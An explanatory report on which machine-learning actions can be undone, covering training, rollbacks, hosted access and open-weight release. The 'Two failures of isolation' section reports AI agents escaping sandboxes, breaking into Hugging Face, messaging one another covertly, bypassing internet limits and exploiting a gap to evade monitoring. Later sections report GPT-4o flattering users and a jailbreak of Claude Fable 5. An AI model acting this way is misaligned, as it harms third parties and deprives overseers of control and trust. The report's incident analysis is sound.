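# Irreversible actions in machine-learning deployment: training a model, publishing it, and the limits of untraining

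## What makes an action in machine learning reversible or irreversible?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. They gather data, train the model, test it, put it to work for users and sometimes publish it for anyone to download. They can undo some of these steps within a minute, but others are permanent. How much care a step deserves beforehand depends on whether it can be undone, which does not follow from how large or public the step looks. A company can shut down a service with millions of users in an afternoon, while an engineer who erases one ordinary file may destroy something that nobody can make again.

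### One model, from data to publication

Suppose a company wants a language model to draft replies to its customers' letters. A team first cleans several years of old letters and replies and stores them as a dataset. The model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its reply to a given letter. The weights start out random. Training software feeds the model examples from the dataset, measures how far its output is from the real reply, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and the whole process is called a training run. In practice, the company would more likely use fine-tuning, which means taking weights that someone else had already trained on general text and training them a little further on its own letters.

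A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without help from the people who trained it, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Whether an action in machine learning can be undone therefore usually depends on who has the file and how many copies exist.

During training, the team periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If training goes wrong on Tuesday, the team can resume from Monday's checkpoint. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* recommends saving versions of the dataset too, and recording which version each model was trained on, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the run.

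The team next evaluates a checkpoint on letters not used in training, looking for wrong or harmful replies. If the results are good enough, the team puts the checkpoint into service. The version that serves real users is called the production model. Teams rarely switch versions all at once. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes several more cautious methods. In a canary deployment, the new version first receives a small share of the traffic, and engineers monitor it as the share grows. In a shadow deployment, both versions receive the letters, but users see only the old version's replies. If the new version performs poorly, engineers can replace it with an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

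Up to this point, the weights have stayed on machines that the company controls. The company may now offer hosted access, which lets outsiders send text to the model and receive text back over the internet, through a web page or an API (an interface through which other people's programs send requests). The weights stay on servers that the developer or a contracted provider controls. Or the company may publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. People often call such models "open source", but the release usually leaves out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

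People who download the weights can make derivatives, which are new models produced by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the original. If the company later regrets the release, it can withdraw the model, which means it stops supplying it. A recall would mean getting back or disabling the copies that other people already hold. Withdrawal and recall are easy to confuse because they may look the same from the company's side.

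### Three questions and a price

There are at least three ways to ask whether an action on a model can be undone, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

An action in machine learning is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, which requires a saved copy of more than the model's weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a paper on language models with separately stored memories and skills, lists what a return to earlier behaviour depends on: the same weights, the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), the same settings for choosing each unit of output, and a machine that executes everything the same way each time. A team that kept last month's weights but changed the tokenizer has therefore kept only part of last month's model. Even selecting a complete old version from a registry does not guarantee identical output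 on different hardware.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on whether the actor controls every copy of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these abilities for each downloaded copy. It can easily restore its own servers to their earlier state by deleting the download page, but the downloaded copies will still run elsewhere.

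The third question is whether anyone can undo the effects on other people. Suppose that for a week the company sends customers letters, written by the model, that wrongly say they have no right to a refund. The company restores the previous version in minutes, and it can delete the faulty weights because it holds every copy. Neither step recovers the receipts that some customers have already thrown away.

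Reversibility is also a matter of degree, because most actions can be undone with some time and money. Beck (2015), a programmer who described how engineers at Facebook worked, reported that reversing a change took seconds in an engineer's private copy of the site, about an hour if only employees had seen it, up to eight hours in the website's code, and two weeks in the mobile apps, which had earlier taken six. The blogger Habibi, in *Reversibility Decays*, suggests comparing the time and money needed to reverse a step with what the step originally took. A change that takes two weeks to make is safely reversible if undoing it takes two days, but close to irreversible if undoing it takes six months.

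It seems better to call an action irreversible only when spending more money or effort would not undo it, or when undoing it would take more than anyone is willing to spend. A cancelled training run has used electricity and weeks of work that can't be recovered, but if such losses made an action irreversible, every action would be, and the term would not distinguish between them.

### One-way and two-way doors

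The best-known version of the distinction comes from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who divided decisions into two types in his letter to shareholders for 2015. Type 1 decisions, or one-way doors, cannot be reversed, and he wanted people to make them slowly, with much consultation. He wanted individuals or small groups with good judgment to quickly make Type 2 decisions, or two-way doors, which can be reversed.

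Bezos was mostly worried about too much caution. As organizations grow, he wrote, they tend to use the heavy process for every decision, which makes them slower and less inventive. In a footnote, he remarked that companies which habitually use the light process for Type 1 decisions go extinct before they get large. A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he added that most decisions need only about 70% of the information one would wish for, provided that one is quick to notice and correct bad ones. Because this advice depends on being able to correct mistakes, it does not support publishing a model's weights with only 70% of the information, since the publisher cannot correct that step afterwards.

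Programmers readily adopted the idea because so many software decisions are easy to reverse. In Google's *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, Kennelly (2024) starts from a strong presumption that this is the case, then lists the exceptions. Feature flags, which turn a function on or off, are easy to undo. Interfaces that other programmers build on are harder to change, and so are open-source libraries. Inside the company, an engineer can talk to every user of a library and update them one by one, but after release a substantial change may break the work of people the engineer has never met. Stored data is also hard to change. A format used only for messages between two servers can change tomorrow, but a format on disk must stay readable for as long as the data is useful, which may be forever. Kennelly also separates risk from irreversibility. A change that might contain a bug is not necessarily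 irreversible, and even a very risky change can be a fine experiment if it is behind a reliable feature flag.

Beck's list of exceptions at Facebook is shorter and rather different. It covers decisions that affect people's privacy, trust or money, or the company's brand. These all concern people outside the engineering team, so they fail the question about effects on others, even though the code itself could be reverted at any time. In Amazon's letter for 2024, Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, describes a two-way door as one through which a person can return with few or no ramifications, so his definition includes the same question. Neither man says much about copies held by other people, which a retailer or website operator seldom has to consider.

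A decision can change from a two-way door (reversible) to a one-way door (irreversible) after it is made. In *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, the software blogger fffej describes a team that adopts a feature-flag service and estimates that leaving it would take a couple of days. Then product managers start using the flags to decide which customers get which features, data scientists run experiments on them, and a dashboard reads from them. Replacing the service in the code is still simple, but moving everyone in the company who relies on it is not. fffej compares reversibility to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy later at a fixed price, but one whose own price only rises.

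Habibi describes making a similar mistake. His team shipped a public API quickly, expecting to improve the design later. Within weeks the team had a better design, but a few dozen developers had already built on the first one, and the team did not want to break their programs. The number of developers grew into the thousands, and after three years the awkward original was still in place. Habibi distinguishes theoretical reversibility, whether a team could undo a decision, from effective reversibility, whether it will, given how its organization makes decisions.

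A production model probably becomes harder to roll back over time in the same way. Staff learn which phrasings work with it, other programs come to depend on the form of its output, and after a year a rollback that once took minutes breaks things all over the company. The remedies fffej proposes also apply here. Companies can write down what makes the decision reversible, estimate what leaving would take and update the estimate from time to time, and test the exit before they need it. Publishing weights, by contrast, is reversible only until the first stranger finishes downloading them, and no maintenance by the developer can keep it reversible after that.

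### Ten common actions

Below, we apply the three questions to ten ordinary actions. We assume that the team maintains its checkpoints and backups, except where the action itself destroys them.

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Does the actor control every copy? | Can anyone undo the effects on others? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Yes: stop it and delete the output | Yes | Hardly any arise | Reversible, minus the computing bill |
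| Fine-tune a model | Yes, from the starting checkpoint | Yes | None arise before deployment | Reversible |
| Send a small share of traffic to a new version | Yes: send the traffic back | Yes | Not entirely, but few people saw the replies | Reversible, and quickly |
| Replace the production model | Yes, if the old weights and settings survive | Yes | Not where users acted on a reply | Mostly reversible, less so with time |
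| Open hosted access | Yes: close the service | Of the weights, yes; of saved outputs, no | Not for past use | Access is reversible, past use is not |
| Overwrite the only checkpoint | No: a new run costs the full price and seldom yields the same weights | No copy is left | Depends on who relied on the model | Irreversible |
| Delete source data | No, once the backups expire | No copy is left, unless outsiders have one | Not for people who needed the records | Irreversible |
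| Give a partner the weights | Only if the partner deletes its copy | No: the developer relies on contract and trust | Depends on what the partner did | Irreversible in technical terms; a contract softens it |
| Publish weights | Only on the developer's own site | No | No | Irreversible |
| Publish a dataset | Only on the publisher's own site | No | No: others have read it and trained on it | Irreversible |

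Hosted access is the most mixed case. The developer can close the service, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developer can also authenticate and block individual users at any time. But users keep the outputs they have already received, and the paper mentions attacks in which outsiders use an API to steal information about the underlying model.

The effects of releasing a dataset can spread to other datasets and models. The Pile, a public text collection of about 1,350 gigabytes, is small enough to host without much trouble, and many later datasets and models have drawn on it, including Meta's LLaMA. Even if every copy of the Pile vanished, the models trained on it would remain. Releasing a dataset that contains private letters does further harm, because people who have read the letters cannot unread them.

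Deletion is irreversible once the backups expire, because no copies remain to restore. Publication is also irreversible, since there are too many copies to recall. People tend to treat deletion as the safe choice when in doubt, and it deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of open models. Habibi calls it the one truly irreversible decision in computing, because engineers can reconstruct nearly everything else with enough effort. "The one" seems too strong, given the last rows of the table.

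If the letter-writing company deletes the old letters and keeps the weights, it can still use the model and fine-tune it on new material, but it cannot rebuild the model. That loss could be considerable. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build fully open search models, points out that organizations that download other people's weights may be unable to proceed if they want a different data mixture, training objective or architecture, because the weights alone are not enough. A developer that deletes its own data has the same problem. Deleting the letters also does not remove what the model learned from them. That would require untraining, which means making the model match one that never saw those letters.

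Deletion can still be the right choice, since customers may have asked for it or the law may require it, but it should be decided slowly. Publication makes deletion less dangerous. If a developer loses its only checkpoint of a private model, the model is gone, but if the model was published, the developer can download it again from someone else who has a copy.

Overwriting a checkpoint mostly hurts the team that did it, while publishing weights helps and harms people who had no part in the decision.

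### Levels of access, and where control ends

Between a model that nobody outside the company has heard of and one that anybody can download lie several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels on the basis of systems that appeared between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed. Only the developer, or one group within it, can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
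2. Gradual or staged release. The developer widens access in steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. Hosted access. Users reach the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers. Midjourney, an image generator that people operate from the chat service Discord, worked in this way.
4. Cloud-based or API access. Users' own programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it, again without receiving the weights.
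5. Downloadable. Users get the weights, though not necessarily the training data or code.
6. Fully open. Everything is available, including the data. The language model GPT-J came out in this form.

The second level, staged release, differs from the others because it describes a schedule rather than an amount of access. A staged release can end at any of the later levels. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, separately. A developer can restrict a hosted model to selected users and can try to do the same with a downloadable one.

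The weights stay with the developer through the fourth level and become downloadable at the fifth. The step from downloadable to fully open matters a lot to someone who wants to study or rebuild a model, but it makes almost no difference to whether the model can be recalled, because the developer has already lost control of the copies.

A developer loses control over copies of a model when the weights first reach a machine it does not run, whether they go to one partner or to the public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line between reversible and irreversible at public availability, after which developers can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, watch usage patterns or shut the system down. That line is sensible for policy but seems slightly too late technically. Solaiman writes that gating a downloadable model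 puts an obstacle in the way but is unreliable, because researchers share within their circles and the developer cannot see who forwards the file. She mentions Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer meant to begin with hosted access only. The weights leaked twelve days later. A developer that shares weights with one partner still has a contract and a known address, which it does not have after a public release.

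Tse and colleagues concede that a provider offering a model through an API has only a narrow view of what its customers finally do with it. But the provider can still shut off access, whereas no one can roll back all the existing copies of a model once its weights are released, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tse and colleagues also observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Holding the weights back for a month therefore keeps both options available, though others go without the model during that month.

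When a developer releases a model's weights, users gain the control that the developer gives up, and this is a large part of the case for open weights. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own machines can be sure of keeping the same version without depending on anyone else, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. A hospital or research group that has built on a model may want its release to be irreversible so that the developer cannot take it away.

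Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated what two large open-weight models required. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in a reduced-precision form, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost more than $200,000 excluding servers. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s, at about $256,000. Tse and colleagues infer from costs of this kind that misuse of the biggest open models is for now mainly limited to well-resourced actors. These costs limit the effects of publication, but the developer does not control them. Users can rent the hardware by the hour, and derivative models can be small enough to need much less of it. A small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger one already ran on a personal computer.

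## How much of a training run or a hosted deployment can be undone?

If a training run produces an unwanted result, the team can delete it or resume training from a checkpoint saved before the problem arose. The team cannot recover the time and money spent on the run, or take back any data it disclosed along the way, such as customers' letters sent to an outside firm for labelling.

### When training is reversible

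Apart from those costs, a team can undo a training run if it has kept a usable checkpoint, no copy of the weights has left its machines, the run was isolated from other systems, and nothing that happened during the run has changed anything outside it. Isolation is the main precaution against outside effects, but it does not rule them out, because staff might still show the output of a fully isolated run to a customer who then acts on it.

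To continue training exactly where it left off, a team needs a checkpoint that contains the weights, a record of how far the software had got through the data, and the software's internal state, which usually includes running averages of the recent adjustments to every weight. Such a checkpoint can take up several times as much space as the weights alone, so teams keep some checkpoints and overwrite others. If a run suddenly fails, the team knows which checkpoint to return to, but when unwanted behaviour builds up over weeks, every recent checkpoint may contain some of it.

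In the simplest kind of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. It only produces numbers, so developers need to give little thought to isolating it, and a stopped run leaves no effects on other systems. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When a task involves writing and running programs, the model acts on real computers during training. Developers try to confine these actions to sandboxes, which are virtual computers with little or no access to other systems.

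### Two failures of isolation in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, running programs and using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some of the agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site many developers use to publish and download models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to its messaging platform. Agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had hacked four other, unnamed services.

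Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the evaluation lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts around the models it offers to customers. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An internal model may therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than the version sold to customers.

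OpenAI also describes earlier failures during training, which, unlike evaluation, changes a model's weights. In May, agents in reinforcement-learning runs began leaving messages for one another although OpenAI had given them no means of communicating, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not realise how much it mattered, so the company repaired the damaged system and resumed its evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI for a total of six days, but they concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Most of what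 is known about the training failures therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could stop its agents only once it knew what they were doing. Its security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors knowing about the incident.

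Hugging Face could repair only some of the damage. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Replacing credentials makes the stolen ones useless, but nothing similar can be done for stolen private data. Test questions that were public even briefly may end up in later models' training data, which would make the questions less useful for testing those models.

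OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which keeps more options open than deleting them because investigators can still run experiments on the model. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer. In another post that August, OpenAI wrote that its stricter security standards had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems had become more frequent as the run went on, so a team in this position has no obvious checkpoint to return to.

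The second failure was much smaller. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. This run continued for far longer, though the alert may not have been in that class.

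OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though its scoring already penalised what the agent had done. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company then paused all other training of its most capable models, and stopped testing them or using them with tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had barred internet access and set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says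 it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The questions to the chatbot probably harmed nobody, but both cases suggest that designing a run to be isolated is not enough reason to count it as reversible. The team also needs to test the barriers and have a way to stop the run within minutes.

### Rolling back a production model

Because a developer cannot isolate a production model from its users, it relies on being able to return quickly to the previous version, and it has to prepare for this before the new version serves anyone. The developer saves the weights under a version number, together with everything it has adjusted to suit them: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each user's text), the settings that control how the model chooses words, and the code that reads the model's output. It keeps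 the old version running, or at least ready to load.

The team then sends a small share of the traffic to the new version. Suppose the letter-writing company receives 10,000 letters a day and sends 1% of them, or 100, to this version. If it makes a serious mistake in one letter out of every thousand, the chance of at least one mistake on the first day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. After a week the chance is about 50%. If the new version handled every letter, it would make about ten such mistakes a day. A small share therefore exposes fewer customers to mistakes, but the team also takes longer to discover rare faults, and a day without mistakes is only weak evidence that the version works well.

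Meanwhile, the team compares the two versions on measures such as complaints, failed requests and the number of drafts that employees rewrite, and someone reads a sample of the replies. The team should decide beforehand what result would trigger a rollback and who may order one. For example, it might roll back if the new version draws twice as many complaints per letter as the old one. Without a trigger, a team that could roll back in minutes may spend days discussing whether the complaints are bad enough. This illustrates Habibi's distinction between what a team could undo and what it will undo.

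Restoring the old weights is often the easy part of rolling back a deployment. If the team leaves the new system prompt in place, the old model receives instructions nobody tested it with. If the new version stored its records in a new format, the old software may not be able to read them.

The team also has to deal with caches, which store earlier results so the system doesn't have to compute them again. A cache of finished replies can keep serving the faulty model's replies after the team has switched the model off. A cache of intermediate results works only with the weights that produced it, so the team has to empty it or keep a separate one for each version. Unfinished conversations are also a problem, because the restored model's input includes the faulty version's earlier replies.

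### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had to roll back a model on a very large scale in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in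 GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback took about as long as the release, so the update was easy to reverse by Habibi's measure, which compares the resources needed to undo a step with those needed to take it.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on safety tests mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Expert employees talked with the model, and a small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their reactions. The results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems. Some of the expert testers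 said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' reactions were a poor guide, since people can prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. They had probably also helped to cause the sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because more ratings from people who enjoy flattery would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. More traffic is useful in cases like the example of the letters, where it would sooner or later reveal the rare mistake.

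OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, to test for sycophancy, and in some cases to add a trial phase for volunteers. It also concedes that its tests will not catch everything and that it will keep learning about subtle problems from real use. This policy is defensible for a hosted model because the developer can act on what it learns.

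### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model without replacing it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models available.

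The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after suspending it. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed no unusual danger, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had objected in June that suspending models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but its objection has some force, because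 a suspension that is easy to impose can be imposed for weak reasons. Still, the government did not have to be certain before it acted, since it could let the model return if the danger turned out to be small.

The Fable 5 service that Anthropic restored differed from the one it had suspended. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests during routine programming more often than before.

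In its June statement, Anthropic described the order as recalling a model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This report calls that a withdrawal, because the customers had never held the weights. That also let Anthropic end everyone's access at once, including for customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

### What a rollback leaves behind

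Someone who sent an angry message on Saturday with GPT-4o's encouragement could not unsend it after the rollback. An agent may act without waiting for a person. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitoring system identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. It recommends asking the user to compare the agent's actions with the intended work and to review any changes. The user may be able to restore an altered file from a backup, but can only send a correction after a mistaken email. Requiring approval before such actions would prevent some of these cases.

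Users may also depend on the version a developer removes. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o rollback that many people now rely on its models in their daily lives and ask them for deeply personal advice. But the sycophantic version was in full use for only a few days, and Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few people can have reorganised their work around either.

A hosted model also leaves records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of misbehaviour, where users' settings let it use their data to improve its models. After a rollback, such records can help the developer identify who received bad replies.

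Records from a faulty model version can carry its fault into the next model. If a developer trained a later version on the ratings that users gave to a sycophantic one, the training would reward the same flattery. The developer can avoid this by labeling each record with the version that produced it and excluding the faulty version's records from training. This has to happen before the next run starts, because removing the records' influence from a trained model would require untraining.

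Other companies may also train on the outputs, and the original developer has no control over their records. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using it to copy the abilities of its Claude models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

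Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. But it competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The number of exchanges does not measure how much training on them improved the companies' models.

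Blocking the accounts was difficult because some of the traffic came through commercial services that resell access. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Releasing a better model did not help either. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

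Distillation is much slower and less exact than copying a file. Someone who downloads published weights gets the whole model at once, whereas these companies needed many thousands or millions of exchanges to imitate some of Claude's abilities. That gave Anthropic a chance to notice them and intervene, but it could not take back the answers it had supplied, and rolling Claude back to an earlier version would not change a rival's model. Anthropic adds that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. If a rival publishes such a model's weights, no one can recall them.

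## Can a published model be called back?

To call back a published model, its developer would have to persuade or force everyone who downloaded it to delete their copy. The developer usually does not know who they are, and some of them will have passed the model on.

### From one file to many

Many open-weight models first appear on Hugging Face, where the developer uploads the weights, the settings that software needs to run them, and a description called a model card. When someone's program first uses the model, it typically downloads the files and saves them in a local cache to avoid downloading them again, so that person may have a copy without having decided to keep one.

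Other people then publish versions of their own. Some re-upload the identical file, creating a mirror. Others compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, a method called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware with some loss of quality. Others fine-tune the model or merge its weights with those of another. Companies that rent out computing power also load the weights onto their own servers and sell hosted access to the model. The developer cannot cut off their customers because it does not run those servers.

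*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed versions were made directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models all descend from those two. If IBM deleted its page, someone who found a model from the last generation through a search would have no reason to notice. The map is incomplete because it depends on uploaders naming the model they started from, and about a third of all the models had no model card.

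Download counts for open models are very large, though it is hard to say what they measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and put their total downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million. The report elsewhere gives a total of over 3 billion for the same models, but the lower figure agrees with its totals by region.

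These figures count requests for a model's files, not people. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program makes such a request, so a test program that fetches a model every night adds thirty a month. A company can also download a model once and run it on thousands of machines. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) removed some of the repetition by counting at most one download of a model per user per day, and still counted 2.2 billion between June 2020 and August 2025. Neither count includes copies people passed to one another directly. The download count on a model's page is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of copies in existence.

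People also often get a model from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any account. It publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, and had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. If a developer deleted its own page, the copies on such an account would remain.

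When Alibaba changed its mind about openness, it could close only the models it had not yet published. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that from September 2025 the company offered its most capable new language models only through its API. By then, outside developers had started on 113,000 variations of the earlier Qwen models, by the article's count. Alibaba had not tried to withdraw those, and the new policy did not affect them.

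### Controls that end with the download

Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit access to it, update it or shut it down. The loss of monitoring is probably the most serious, because the other controls depend on it. The developer gets no alert like the one that led OpenAI to stop its escaped agents. But this privacy is also one of the main reasons for publishing weights. In its 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that people who run a model on their own computers need not share data with its developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. This lets a hospital keep its patients' records private, but it also prevents the developer from seeing when someone uses the model to write fraudulent letters.

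Once a model's weights are published, access limits stop working, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account and send it as many requests as their hardware allows. By contrast, when accounts were copying Claude's answers, Anthropic could at least ban them.

Developers who publish a model's weights also lose the ability to force updates. Anthropic could impose its new classifier on every user of Claude Fable 5, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a corrected version. Careful users will probably install it, but people who liked the fault will keep using the old version.

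The developer's safety tests also become less informative over time, because they apply to the exact file tested, and a fine-tuned or merged derivative may behave differently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation of derivatives.

A third-party company that hosts the model gains most of the powers the developer gave up. It can monitor its customers, block them, or stop offering the model. This is better than having nobody in control, but each host sets its own rules, and a customer blocked by one host can try another.

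### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published a model called WizardLM-2 by mistake on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. It was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft tried to take WizardLM-2 back by deleting it from both sites within hours.

The team apologised publicly on 16 April, in a post that Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. It said it had not released a model for months, did not know the current release process well, and had "accidentally missed" a required step called toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats, hateful remarks and similar text. The team said it was completing the test.

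404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority found that the model's channel on Discord, a chat service, seemed to contain a link to several mirrors. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The outlet concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet.

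Companies also offered WizardLM-2. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, put it on its servers almost as soon as it appeared. After Microsoft withdrew it, OctoAI kept offering it as an experimental model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI noticed that the deletion had increased interest in the model, because people on Reddit assumed it must be toxic and wanted to try it.

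OctoAI then had Vijil, a company that sells model evaluations, run the missing toxicity test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better, and the Mixtral model it came from scored 89.46. Averaging the published category results over all 9,900 prompts gives slightly different figures, about 98.9% and 90.4%, but nearly the same gap. Both companies had a commercial interest, and only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, of which WizardLM-2 passed 96%. The test also does not measure whether a model can help with harmful tasks such as breaking into computers. Still, on this evidence WizardLM-2 was less toxic than a model that anyone could already download.

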